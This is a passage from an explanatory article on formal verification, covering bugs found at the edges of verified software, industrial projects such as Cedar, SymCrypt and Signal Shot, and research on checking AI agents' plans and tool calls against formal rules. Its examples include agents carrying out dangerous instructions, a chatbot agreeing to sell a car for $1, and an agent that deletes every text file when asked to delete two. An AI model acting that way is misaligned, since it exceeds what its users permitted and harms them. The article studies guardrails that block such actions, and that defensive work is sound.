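The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, in a C++ function that reserves memory for arrays. For an array of n bytes, the function reserves 24 + n bytes, with the extra 24 used for bookkeeping. Computers usually store such sizes as 64-bit numbers, which return to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes out as 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. Data read into the array can then overwrite neighbouring memory. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the error. Verus and SPARK would have required a proof that this addition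 cannot overflow, but nobody had verified the runtime. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

The other bug was the crash in the unverified archive reader. The reader allocated as much memory as the archive listed for a file, without checking that figure against the archive's size. A listed size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and stop. The standard unzip program checks the listed size first.

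The clean result for lean-zip's own code is impressive, but it may not be mainly due to the theorem about compression and decompression. Lean prevents many memory errors even in unverified programs, and the experiment did not include an unverified Lean program for comparison. The fuzzers also tested mainly for crashes and memory faults, so they provide less evidence about whether the output was correct.

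### Bugs at the edges of verified software

Earlier tests of verified software found bugs in similar places. Xuejun Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs with a well-defined result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs, since a disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) describes three years of this work, in which they reported more than 325 bugs.

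Tests with Csmith found errors in CompCert's front end, which had no proof at that time, but none in the verified translations that follow it. After Leroy's team repaired the front end, about six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no further case in which CompCert produced code with the wrong result. In every other compiler tested, Csmith found errors in the stages corresponding to CompCert's verified ones. This comparison is stronger evidence for verification than the lean-zip experiment, because all the compilers received the same kind of test.

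One CompCert problem came from the formal model of the processor. A PowerPC instruction has only 16 bits for a certain number, but the model omitted this limit, so CompCert could generate an instruction that was correct in the model but did not exist on the chip. The assembler, which turns the compiler's output into machine code, rejected the instruction, so the mistake caused a failed build rather than a wrong result.

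Distributed systems, which run on several computers that exchange messages, depend more heavily on their surroundings. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues read and tested the code of three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. None was in the verified protocols, which are hard to get right. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the protocols to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

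The consequences could still be serious. In Verdi, for example, a server that crashed while replacing its saved state could lose data. The proof assumed that saved data would survive a crash, but the code that saved it did not ensure this. Such assumptions concern a small part of the trusted computing base, so testers know where to concentrate. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit for these parts that automatically detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

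Developers and users may disagree about whether such bugs count against the verification. In February 2026 the firm Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from CE Labs, which had verified parts of them. CE Labs replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (Symbolic Software, 2026) disputes this and accuses CE Labs of closing the firm's proposed fixes. Either way, a customer who installs a partly verified library runs all of it, so the supplier should say clearly which parts have proofs.

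### Secrets that leak through time

All the bugs so far make a program do something that its specification or its language forbids. A program can also do exactly what its specification requires and still reveal a secret through the time it takes. Suppose that a server checks a secret code of 16 bytes like this:

```
equal(a, b) returns result
    ensures result = true if and only if a = b

    for i from 0 to 15 do
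        if a[i] ≠ b[i] then return false
    return true
```

A verifier can prove the postcondition, but the loop stops at the first wrong byte, so a guess whose first byte is right takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can measure the difference tries all 256 values for the first byte, keeps the slowest and moves on to the next byte. This takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 different guesses, although noisy measurements may require many repetitions. Without the timing information, the attacker might have to try all 256¹⁶ = 2¹²⁸ possible codes.

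A safer version always examines all 16 bytes and reports the result at the end. Both versions satisfy the same postcondition, so the specification does not distinguish between them. A compiler that preserves only results could turn the safer version back into the faster one.

The model therefore has to include timing. One method is to record every branch the program takes and every memory address it uses, then prove that this record is the same whatever the secret is. The guarantee depends on the assumption that nothing else affects the running time.

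In 2018 researchers revealed that this assumption was wrong for most modern processors. The Spectre attack exploits the way a processor predicts which way a branch will go and starts executing instructions before the branch condition has been checked. Suppose that a program reads a[i] only after checking that i < length(a), and a verifier has proved that it never reads outside the array. The processor may predict that the check will succeed and read outside the array anyway. It discards the result if the prediction is wrong, but the read can change which data are in the processor's fast memory, and an attacker can detect that change by timing later reads. Alan Coopersmith, an Oracle engineer, observed on a security mailing list that formal proofs gave no protection against Spectre or the related attack Meltdown, because processors did not behave as the models assumed (Coopersmith (2026),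 in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*).

### Hardware that changes its contents

Models of programs usually also assume that memory keeps its contents until the program changes them. The termination proof for the division program relied on this when it treated b as constant because the loop never changes it. Suppose the program is dividing 17 by 5, and after the first pass, when q = 1 and r = 12, a single bit flip changes b from 5 to 4. The loop then reduces r to 8, 4 and finally 0, and returns a quotient of 4 with no remainder. This answer is wrong whether the divisor is 5 or 4, even though every step followed the program.

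Radiation and worn-out components cause such faults at random, and attackers can cause them on purpose. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which may belong to another program.

Memory errors can also defeat a checker. In 2003 Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel attacked Java, which relies on type checking to keep untrusted programs from harming the computer. They wrote a program that passed the type checker, then heated the memory chips with a lamp to cause a memory error. If a single bit flipped in the program's memory, the program had about a 70% chance of taking control. Lean's kernel is also a type checker, though an attacker who can only submit an exported proof has far less influence over what happens in memory.

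Random hardware faults are a minor problem for a finished proof, since anyone can check it again on a different machine. But a verified program in a car or a power station has to give the right answer the first time, so engineers use memory that detects and corrects flipped bits, or run the same calculation on several processors and compare the results.

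## Verifying software in use, and what it costs

Most software that people depend on has no proofs, and its developers keep changing it. Anyone who wants to verify it has to choose the parts that matter most and then connect the proofs to the code that customers run. Three recent projects made this connection in different ways. Amazon Web Services (AWS) tests its access-control software, Cedar, against a verified model. Microsoft proves theorems about the production code of SymCrypt, its cryptographic library. The company Runtime Verification rewrote part of a Linux camera driver and is verifying the new version.

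| Project | What the proofs are about | What connects them to the original program |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | A separate model written in Lean | About 100 million random comparisons a night |
| SymCrypt | The production code, written in Rust | Automatic translation from Rust to Lean |
| Linux camera driver | A new version in Rust | Random comparisons with the old C code |

### Cedar

Cedar is a language for rules about who may do what, such as which employees may open a file. One requirement is that a rule forbidding a request always overrides a rule permitting it. AWS has written two programs that apply these rules, one in Rust for production and one in Lean as the specification. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, explains that AWS feeds the same random inputs to both programs every night and releases no new version until their outputs agree.

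Proofs about the Lean model can take fairly little work. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that proving the soundness of Cedar's validator, which checks rules for mistakes before anyone uses them, took 18 person-days. But customers run the Rust program, and only tests check that it matches the model. If the two programs disagreed on one random input in a billion, running 100 million tests a night would have about a 10% chance of revealing this on the first night and a 95% chance within a month. If they disagreed only when a name contained one particular sequence of eight characters, random tests might never find it, but an attacker reading the code could. The advantage of relying on tests is that developers can rewrite the Rust code for speed without repairing any proofs.

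### SymCrypt

SymCrypt provides cryptography for Windows and Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft is gradually moving it from C to Rust. The verification team copies the published standard for each algorithm into Lean, line by line where possible, so that a cryptographer can compare the two. The team can also run the Lean version on the standard's official test cases. Aeneas then translates the production Rust code into Lean, where AI agents prove that the code gives the results the standard requires and never stops with an error.

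*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* gives an example from ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on a secret key that should resist quantum computers. ML-KEM needs many remainders after division by 3,329. Division is slow, so the code multiplies instead:

```
reduce(x) returns r
    requires x < 6658
    ensures  r = remainder of x divided by 3329

    quotient := x · 1290168 / 2³², rounded down
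    r := x − quotient · 3329
```

The number 1,290,168 is 2³²/3,329 rounded up, so the first line approximately divides x by 3,329. For x = 5,000 the quotient is 1 and r is 1,671, which is correct. But rounding up makes the result slightly too large, and at x = 2,173,836 the quotient is 653 instead of 652. The subtraction then gives −1 instead of 3,328. The precondition excludes such values. A tester could try all 6,658 permitted values of x, but ML-KEM's central transformation takes 256 numbers at once, each from 0 to 3,328, so it has more than 10⁹⁰⁰ possible inputs.

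By September 2026 the project had 237,000 lines of Lean covering 16,700 lines of Rust, some of it experimental, and had found minor flaws in deployed code. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports that preview versions of Windows already use the verified code for ML-KEM and for SHA-3, a standard way to compute a short fingerprint of a file.

This guarantee is much stronger than Cedar's, because it covers the production code for every permitted input. It still depends on Aeneas, the Rust compiler and hand-written descriptions of special processor instructions. The proofs do not cover timing leaks, which the team looks for by testing the compiled program.

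### Rewriting old C code

Most of Linux is written in C, which does not stop a program from writing outside its memory. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes Runtime Verification's trial on the code that reads a USB camera's description of its video formats. One memory error in this code became public in 2008, and a second, which attackers used to unlock phones, became public in 2024. The code goes through the description twice, first to count the entries and reserve memory, and then to write them. The 2024 error arose because the first pass could count fewer entries than the second wrote.

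The engineers used language models at every step to help them copy the C code out of Linux, rewrite it in Rust and run both versions on the same automatically varied inputs. After they fixed one mismatch, 54,019 runs showed no difference. As with Cedar, this testing does not prove that the new version always behaves like the old one.

The proofs cover only the Rust version. They show that no input can make it read or write outside its memory, and that the first pass never counts too few entries. As of August 2026, the engineers had not yet proved that the program handles every well-formed description without stopping. An AI prover called Aleph, from the start-up Logical Intelligence, had refuted their first statement of the counting lemma by finding a case where a counter overflows.

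A faithful rewrite also preserves mistakes. Both versions calculated the size of a video frame by multiplying its width, height and bits per pixel as 32-bit numbers, then dividing by 8. For 16,384 × 8,192 pixels with 32 bits each, the product is exactly 2³², which wraps round to 0, so the driver would record a size of zero instead of about half a gigabyte. Comparing the outputs could not reveal the error, because both versions gave the same wrong answer. The engineers noticed it only when a compiler setting made the two versions disagree and they looked at the value itself. The error could make the driver fail but did not let anyone write outside its memory.

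### Attacking verified vehicles

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested whether verification keeps out skilled attackers. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme worked on a small quadcopter, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter and other vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) is an insider account.

Professional hackers, called the Red Team, had full access to the source code and first spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles. They found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and take control.

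The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, including flight control and communication with the ground, in a language that rules out memory errors. They proved that the quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that every valid message it receives eventually reaches the motor controller. The Red Team had another six weeks with the new source code and failed to break in.

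For the second round, the researchers deliberately left some software unverified, since engineers can rarely replace everything in a real vehicle. The quadcopter's mission computer ran the verified kernel seL4, which divided it into two partitions. One contained the verified code for talking to the ground station. The other ran ordinary Linux with a camera application, and the Red Team received full administrator rights there. They destroyed the camera application during a flight, but in six weeks they could not escape their partition or disrupt the quadcopter's flight. Boeing set up its helicopter similarly, and the Red Team could not disrupt that either.

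The programme assumed the hardware was correct and excluded physical attacks. Radio jamming could still stop messages from arriving. The original quadcopter had no security at all, so ordinary precautions might also have defeated the first attacks. The second round is better evidence, because the attackers started inside the computer and could run any code. However, the researchers did not run the same test on an unverified system with the same two partitions, so the results cannot show how much of the protection came from the proofs and how much from the design.

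### Signal Shot

In April 2026 the messaging service Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the organisation that develops Lean launched Signal Shot, a public project to verify Signal's encryption. Bhargavan (2026), in *Software Verification in Lean*, describes the goal as verifying both the Signal protocol and the Signal app. The stages that Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, presented at the launch are more specific:

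- Stage 1A describes the protocols and a possible attacker in Lean, and proves security properties.
- Stage 1B uses Aeneas to translate functions from four of Signal's Rust libraries, and proves them correct one at a time.
- Stage 2 connects the two, to show that the code carries out the protocols.
- Stages 3A and 3B cover the management of sessions between users and the way the protocols work together.

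The plan covers the libraries that encrypt messages and manage keys, but not most of what users see on their phones. People write the specifications, and AI agents can write the proofs. The project had a head start because the company Cryspen had already helped Signal verify parts of its newest encryption code, according to Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*. But at the launch, the organisers were still asking volunteers for specifications and proofs of functions as basic as adding two polynomials.

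By late 2026, the largest result on Signal's code was Google DeepMind's, announced on 10 November as a project of its own. Its AI agents had taken four weeks to prove key security properties of libsignal, the library that contains Signal's encryption. These include the secrecy of messages sent before and after an attacker temporarily gains access to a device. The proofs cover compiled machine code for Arm processors, so they do not depend on the Rust compiler. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol and 5.3 million to show that the machine code follows it.

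Lean checks most of those lines, so nobody has to read them. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, people must trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and the description of the machine. The proofs also assume that the low-level cryptographic components work. SymCrypt's proofs cover components of this kind, but in Microsoft's library, so they do not by themselves justify that assumption.

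The agents found no new flaws in Signal. The specifications might have been too weak to reveal any, so DeepMind put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the system proved the altered version insecure in both cases. This is a good sign, though two known bugs are a small sample.

The proof does not cover the rest of the phone. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, welcomes DeepMind's result. Earlier that year, Schneier had reported that the FBI recovered Signal messages from an iPhone after its owner had deleted the app. The phone had saved copies in its notification database. Correct encryption cannot prevent this, because the phone must decrypt a message to show it in a notification.

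### Time and money

Some of the best-documented time savings come from a project on Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. Move's borrow checker rejects programs that misuse references to data. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, formalised its rules and verified them in 39,000 lines of Lean. This took 27 working days with Claude, according to Lean, against an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs, extended Sergey's patterns and handled routine cases. Sergey still had to find the new proof strategies, and the reasoning about function calls alone took two days.

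Other projects report similar or larger savings:

| Work | Time with AI | Comparison without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Move borrow checker | 27 working days | 5 to 6 months (estimate) |
| One more algorithm for SymCrypt | About a week for an agent and a few days of human review | About 6 months for one part of ML-KEM, early in the project |
| Repairing old SPARK proofs | About an hour | Several days (estimate) |
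| Signal's core encryption code | 4 weeks | Years (estimate) |

Nobody did the same verification both with and without AI, and most of the estimates come from people who were pleased with the result. The SymCrypt team declines to calculate a saving because its other tools improved at the same time. The figures also leave out the cost of running the models. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* notes that DeepMind has not disclosed what its project cost. The savings are still too large to dismiss, especially compared with the more than 20 person-years that seL4 took.

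AI has not made the proofs short, and someone has to maintain them. SymCrypt has about 14 lines of Lean for every line of Rust. For two programs on the Ethereum blockchain, *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) reports between five and nine lines of Lean for every byte of compiled code.

### Why proofs need maintenance

A proof applies to one exact version of a program. If a developer makes a loop handle four numbers at a time instead of one, the old invariant no longer describes the loop, even if the results are the same. A new feature may change the specification too. Microsoft treats a broken proof as a useful signal that either the proof needs an update or the change has introduced an error.

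Proofs can also break when the program hasn't changed. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes SPARK code for copying data safely in memory, which Ochem had verified seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but a newer version of the prover could no longer complete the proof. Ochem knew how to repair it but put it off for years, because it was hard to justify spending days on code already known to be right.

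An AI agent did it in about an hour, after a short discussion of strategy. The agent then cut the time limit the prover needed for each check from 600 seconds to 120. It had unusually good material, since the old annotations explained why the code was correct and the prover identified each check that failed. This was a single small program, and Ochem is the product chief of AdaCore, the company behind SPARK.

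An agent making repairs in SPARK can weaken the specifications or change what the program does, because the specifications are part of the source code. A reviewer has to check that it did neither. SymCrypt's agents work only on the separate Lean files and don't need to change the production code.

### Can patching keep up?

Security is the most urgent reason to verify software despite the cost. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* reports that Mozilla, with the help of Claude Mythos and other AI models, found and fixed 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser within a month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can use such models too, and they need only one bug that defenders have missed. Galois therefore wants developers to prove that critical parts, such as access control and memory isolation, are free of certain kinds of bugs. Although Galois works on verification,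 it admits that the tools are fragmented and that the cost has been prohibitive.

The Firefox figures also show that AI can speed up repairs. Defenders who search their own code may remove many bugs before attackers find them. But they cannot tell from such a search whether any bugs remain, and not all users install a patch the day it appears. A proof can rule out a whole class of errors in the part of a system it covers. HACMS suggests that this part can be small if it limits the damage the rest of the system can do.

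Specifications are now a larger obstacle than proofs. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepMind's researchers found that most of their effort on Signal went into specifications rather than proofs. They had the advantage that cryptographers had already spent years studying what Signal should guarantee. Few companies have comparable research to draw on for their own software.

Old code is also hard to verify, because the people writing the proofs have to work out from the code what it was meant to do. Fisher and colleagues therefore advised against verifying existing programs at all. SymCrypt shows that this advice no longer holds everywhere, although its algorithms have precise public standards and Rust makes the proofs easier. For old code without a standard, developers can start by proving a modest property, such as that the code never crashes. *ProofStudio* (2026) cites a project in which Anthropic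 and the company Theorem used Claude to prove this for 239 functions in 123 open-source libraries, under stated assumptions and limits on input size.

When requirements change every week, a full specification may be out of date before anyone has finished the proof. Fisher and colleagues expected that full proofs would always be too expensive for some products, such as entertainment websites, unless regulators or insurers demanded them. Lighter tools suit such work better. Facebook's analyser Infer checked each change to the company's apps in under ten minutes, but only for a few kinds of error.

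Skilled people are scarce too. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. AI agents can take over much of the proof writing, but someone still has to judge whether a theorem correctly describes what the software should do, and that takes training. Microsoft tries to involve its programmers in this work by showing them each theorem's preconditions and postconditions on a web page, so they can spot mistakes without learning Lean.

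Several start-ups promise to automate more of the process, but their best public results are in mathematics. According to de Moura, Harmonic's system reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Axiom's system solved all 12 problems of that year's Putnam competition for university students. Cade Metz of The New York Times reports that a newer company, &Truth, wants to verify software in hours or days instead of the years it takes experts, but it has not yet done so.

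Kleppmann observes that users still bear much of the cost of bugs. Fisher and colleagues suggested that verification might become a very good investment if software companies in some industries had to pay for the damage from bugs.

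## Checking an AI agent's plans and actions against formal rules

An AI agent that issues refunds or moves money acts through *tools*, which are functions that other software provides. Its plan is a list of tool calls, which makes it a short program that may run only once. A plain list of actions has no loops and needs no invariants, so a checker can work through it almost instantly. This speed makes checking practical for a program that few people would spend days proving correct.

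### Stepping through a plan

Planning researchers describe each action by its preconditions and effects, as STRIPS did, usually in a notation called PDDL. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) defines a plan as valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state satisfies the goal. A validator starts from the initial state and checks each action in order, applying its effects if its preconditions hold. VAL, a widely used validator for PDDL, reports the first action that fails and its unmet preconditions.

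Suppose a company has $900 in savings and $300 in its current account. An agent has to pay a supplier $700 and send a confirmation. Any payment above $500 needs a manager's approval. The agent has four tools:

```
transfer(x)          from savings to the current account
    requires savings ≥ x
    ensures  savings falls by x, current rises by x

pay(x)               from the current account to the supplier
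    requires current ≥ x
    requires x ≤ 500 or approved
    ensures  current falls by x, paid

ask_manager()
    ensures  approved

confirm()
    requires paid
    ensures  confirmed
```

The agent proposes to transfer 400, pay 700, ask the manager and send the confirmation:

| Step | Preconditions | Savings afterwards | Current account afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `transfer(400)` | 900 ≥ 400 holds | 500 | 700 |
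| `pay(700)` | 700 ≥ 700 holds; "700 ≤ 500 or approved" fails | – | – |
| `ask_manager()` | Not reached | – | – |
| `confirm()` | Not reached | – | – |

The account has enough money, but nobody has approved the payment yet. Swapping the second and third steps makes the plan valid. If the bank let both versions run, each would produce an approval, a payment, a confirmation and the same final balances, so a test of the outcome alone could not distinguish them.

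The validator calculates with the actual balances. A program verifier can also find every starting state in which the corrected plan works, by working backwards through the plan as it does with code. The payment needs at least 700 in the current account, so before the transfer of 400 that account must hold at least 300, and savings must hold at least 400.

### Propose, check, try again

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University proposed combining language models with sound checkers of this kind. The model guesses plans, and outside checkers, called critics, determine whether each plan is correct. The model can also help people fill gaps in the description of a problem.

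*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on four scheduling tasks. The model returns a plan in a fixed format. One critic checks the format, and others then check the constraints. For a trip through several cities, they check that the flights exist, that each stay has the right length, and that the traveller is in the right city for each event. If a critic finds an error, the program sends the plan back to the model with a list of what is wrong, for up to ten rounds. One such list included a room that broke its minimum-nights rule and a breakfast on the third day that did not appear in the data.

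| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed travel itineraries | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trips through several cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting friends around a city | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Finding a time in several calendars | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

Part of the gain came from having ten attempts instead of one. The error messages also helped, at least on calendar scheduling, where the smaller GPT-4o mini did consistently worse when told only that its proposed time did not work. Naming just the first error worked about as well as listing them all.

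The critics guarantee that any plan the system returns satisfies the constraints they check, but they don't guarantee that it finds a plan. GPT-4o still failed on 60% of the trips. The critics were also the benchmarks' own scoring code, so they tested exactly what the score measured. Most real tasks come without such code, although GPT-4-Turbo wrote critics that worked just as well after small corrections.

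A second language model is a poor substitute for a sound checker. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave agents tasks in which any action with an unmet precondition ended the attempt. Such actions ended 67% of a simple agent's attempts at solvable tasks, and 66% when the researchers added a critic, which was the same model reading the same history. The agents could check the current state at any time but did so before only 7% of their actions. All four models tested were from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 generation, and the researchers excluded models trained for long reasoning.

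### How well models now plan by themselves

Reasoning models have made the title "LLMs Can't Plan" out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the International Planning Competition, and they later extended the comparison to a 2026 model. Each model received the PDDL description and had to write the whole plan without tools, and VAL checked the result. In a second version of the tasks, they replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which doesn't affect a conventional planner because it doesn't use the meanings of names.

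| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the domains despite the random names, so memory may have helped it there. In the other four domains, which it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks with the random names. It solved all 45 tasks in one domain, where Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but only 16 of 45 in a domain about planetary rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The conventional planners ran on a single processor core for at most 30 minutes per task, while the language models needed far more computing power.

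Even the best model failed on 115 of the 360 tasks. A language model can return an invalid plan that looks valid, so its plans still need a validator.

### Plans that depend on what the agent finds out

The competition tasks came with a complete description of the starting state, but an agent that has to cancel a flight reservation does not know at the start when the customer booked. Its plan has to branch, and a checker has to cover every branch before the agent learns which one it will take. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) does this by having the model write its plan as a small program, which the verifier Dafny then checks.

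In the Soteria example, an airline allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking, and only after the agent has checked that the customer has not flown any part of the trip. The model's plan looks up the reservation, calculates the hours since booking, and cancels if the answer is at most 24. Otherwise it refuses. To enforce the airline's second rule, the verifier records the calls along each path and requires every cancellation to come after a check on the same reservation that found no flown flights. The plan cancels without this check, so it fails verification. Soteria returns the error, and the model repairs the plan before any tool has run. The verifier also proves that the plan cannot get stuck, which here means that "at most 24" and "more than 24" cover every possible number of hours.

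This proof covers only the plan, and the agent may depart from it. Soteria therefore checks each call before it runs and blocks any that would break a rule. The agent can then consult the plan for another option. In 207 tasks with four models, the agents never broke a formal rule, while the alternatives that He and colleagues tested reached at most 93% compliance. Perfect compliance follows from the design, since Soteria blocks violations. The better evidence is that agents also completed more tasks, by between 4.7 and 43.9 percentage points compared with the best alternative. Blocking actions often leaves an agent unable to finish its task, and a verified plan seems to prevent much of this.

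### Checking one action at a time

Many systems check only the agent's next action. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a language for rules with three parts: an event that triggers the rule, a condition to check, and a response. In ordinary words, one of their examples is:

```
when  the agent is about to transfer money
if    the recipient is not a verified family member
then  ask the user before going ahead
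```

A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action or make the model reconsider. In tests with an agent that writes and runs code, AgentSpec caught more than 90% of the unsafe programs. Without rules, an agent controlling a household robot carried out up to 79% of dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, in some categories. With rules, it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules' conditions took a few milliseconds. The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the benchmarks' risks, so the results show how well rules stop dangers already described.

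AgentSpec's conditions are ordinary Python functions. Erik Meijer, a designer of programming languages, wants agents to write their plans in a logical language that a solver can check before anything runs. In a talk, Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, uses the case of a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a car for $1. Under his proposal, the dealer first writes down the lowest acceptable price of each model. The agent writes the proposed deal as a formula, and the solver searches for a sale that the plan allows and the dealer's rules forbid:

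plan allows (model, price) ∧ price < lowest_price(model)

If the lowest allowed price is $30,000, a price of $1 satisfies this formula, so the system rejects the plan and asks for another. If the solver proves that no sale satisfies the formula, the agent may go ahead.

Meijer would treat every plan as unsafe until a check proves it safe, because a model can easily write a new one. But wrongly rejecting a plan can still harm a customer, who may be refused a refund they are owed. Meijer gives no measurements of how often this would happen.

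### A product that checks tool calls

Amazon Web Services has sold a check of this kind since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The product intercepts agents' tool calls and blocks every call that no rule permits. Customers can write the rules in Cedar, the access-control language that AWS tests against a Lean model. They can also write them in English, and a language model translates them into Cedar.

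In AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, one rule permits refunds below $500 and another forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. Here is how the policy engine would treat three calls:

| Proposed refund | Age of order | "Below $500" permits it? | "More than 90 days" forbids it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 10 days | Yes | No | Allow |
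| $620 | 10 days | No | No | Block |
| $300 | 100 days | Yes | Yes | Block |

The engine has every value in the call, so it only has to evaluate the rules. Mathematical analysis is useful earlier, when somebody writes or changes a rule. For example, it can show that a rule for customers whose status is both "Gold" and "Platinum" will never permit anything. It can also compare two versions of a policy. In one case, the analysis showed that a change to a discount rule allowed additional orders, such as one for 73 limited-edition items, even though the change added a condition and so looked stricter.

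AWS's account gives no error rates. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) tested a separate system that also uses Cedar, on agents working with medical records. An earlier team had written 88 safety rules in English and turned 23 of them into working checks by hand. Mondl and colleagues used language models to translate more of the rules into Cedar, added some technical constraints from the earlier team's software, and replayed recorded runs. The Cedar rules blocked 167 of 300 runs on ordinary tasks that the 23 checks had already made safe by the checks' own standard.

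This shows how much a partial set of rules can leave unchecked, but the new rules may also have been too strict. The agents tried to change a record in 86 of those runs, and Cedar blocked 85 of them. Two of the rules triggered most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before it changes a record. An agent in a live system might do both and try again, but these runs were recordings, so the agent could not respond to being blocked. The experiment did not measure whether agents could still finish their work, and a policy that blocked every change would have scored higher. Mondl and colleagues acknowledge that developers may switch off a policy that interferes too much.

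They also point out that Cedar does not store earlier calls, so it is poorly suited to rules about the order of actions, such as the airline's. The policy engine in *Sapien* (2026) tracks earlier calls. When it blocks a call, it returns the argument that failed and the condition it failed, so the agent can correct the call, as in LLM-Modulo.

### Where the rules themselves go wrong

Every check relies on the tool descriptions. In the payment example, the description of `ask_manager()` lists approval as the result, but a real manager may refuse, so the corrected plan is valid only if the manager agrees. Soteria reduces this risk by comparing each tool's actual result with its description and stopping the agent if they differ. The tool has already run by then, but the agent takes no further steps based on a false assumption.

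Translating a written policy into formal rules can also fail. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model extract rules from the policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop. Automatic checks then repaired or rejected 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop's. One policy required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past that point. The rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote for AgentSpec had similar faults. One rule, meant to prevent harmful spills, banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant.

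Faults like the one in the authentication rule are easy to detect, because a program can compare each rule with the list of tools. Other faults appear only when the rules are applied. Yu and colleagues replayed their rules on records of earlier conversations and found one that would have blocked 96% of the calls it governed in successful runs. With the remaining rules in place, the share of record-changing calls that broke the policy on the airline tasks fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the agent completed at least as many tasks as before.

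*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that nobody can directly check that a written policy and its formal version always permit the same actions, because ordinary language is ambiguous. For Soteria, He and colleagues had a model draft the rules and then compared them with the policy by hand, clause by clause.

Even a faithful translation of a policy into formal rules covers only what the policy mentions, and enforcement cannot add a missing condition later, as *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes. In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer gives the example of an agent asked to delete the files foo.txt and bar.txt. The agent plans to delete every text file because that takes a single step. The plan passes if the specification requires only that the two files be gone afterwards, but fails if the specification also requires all other files to stay as they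 were.

That addition works because a computer can list all its files. AgentSpec's rule about family members has a similar gap, since it would let the agent send a verified relative $10,000 when the user asked for $100. A limit on the amount would catch that mistake, but somebody has to think of it first. To rule out harms that nobody has listed, a checker would need a formal model of everything the agent's actions can affect. Some proposals for safe AI call for such a model.

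## Proving properties of neural networks

A checker can go through an agent's plan one step at a time because each step has a stated meaning, but the neural network that wrote the plan has no such steps. Its short code multiplies the inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function, and repeats this for the next layer. Engineers could prove that this code does its arithmetic correctly and still learn almost nothing about how the network behaves, because the behaviour depends on the weights, which come from training.

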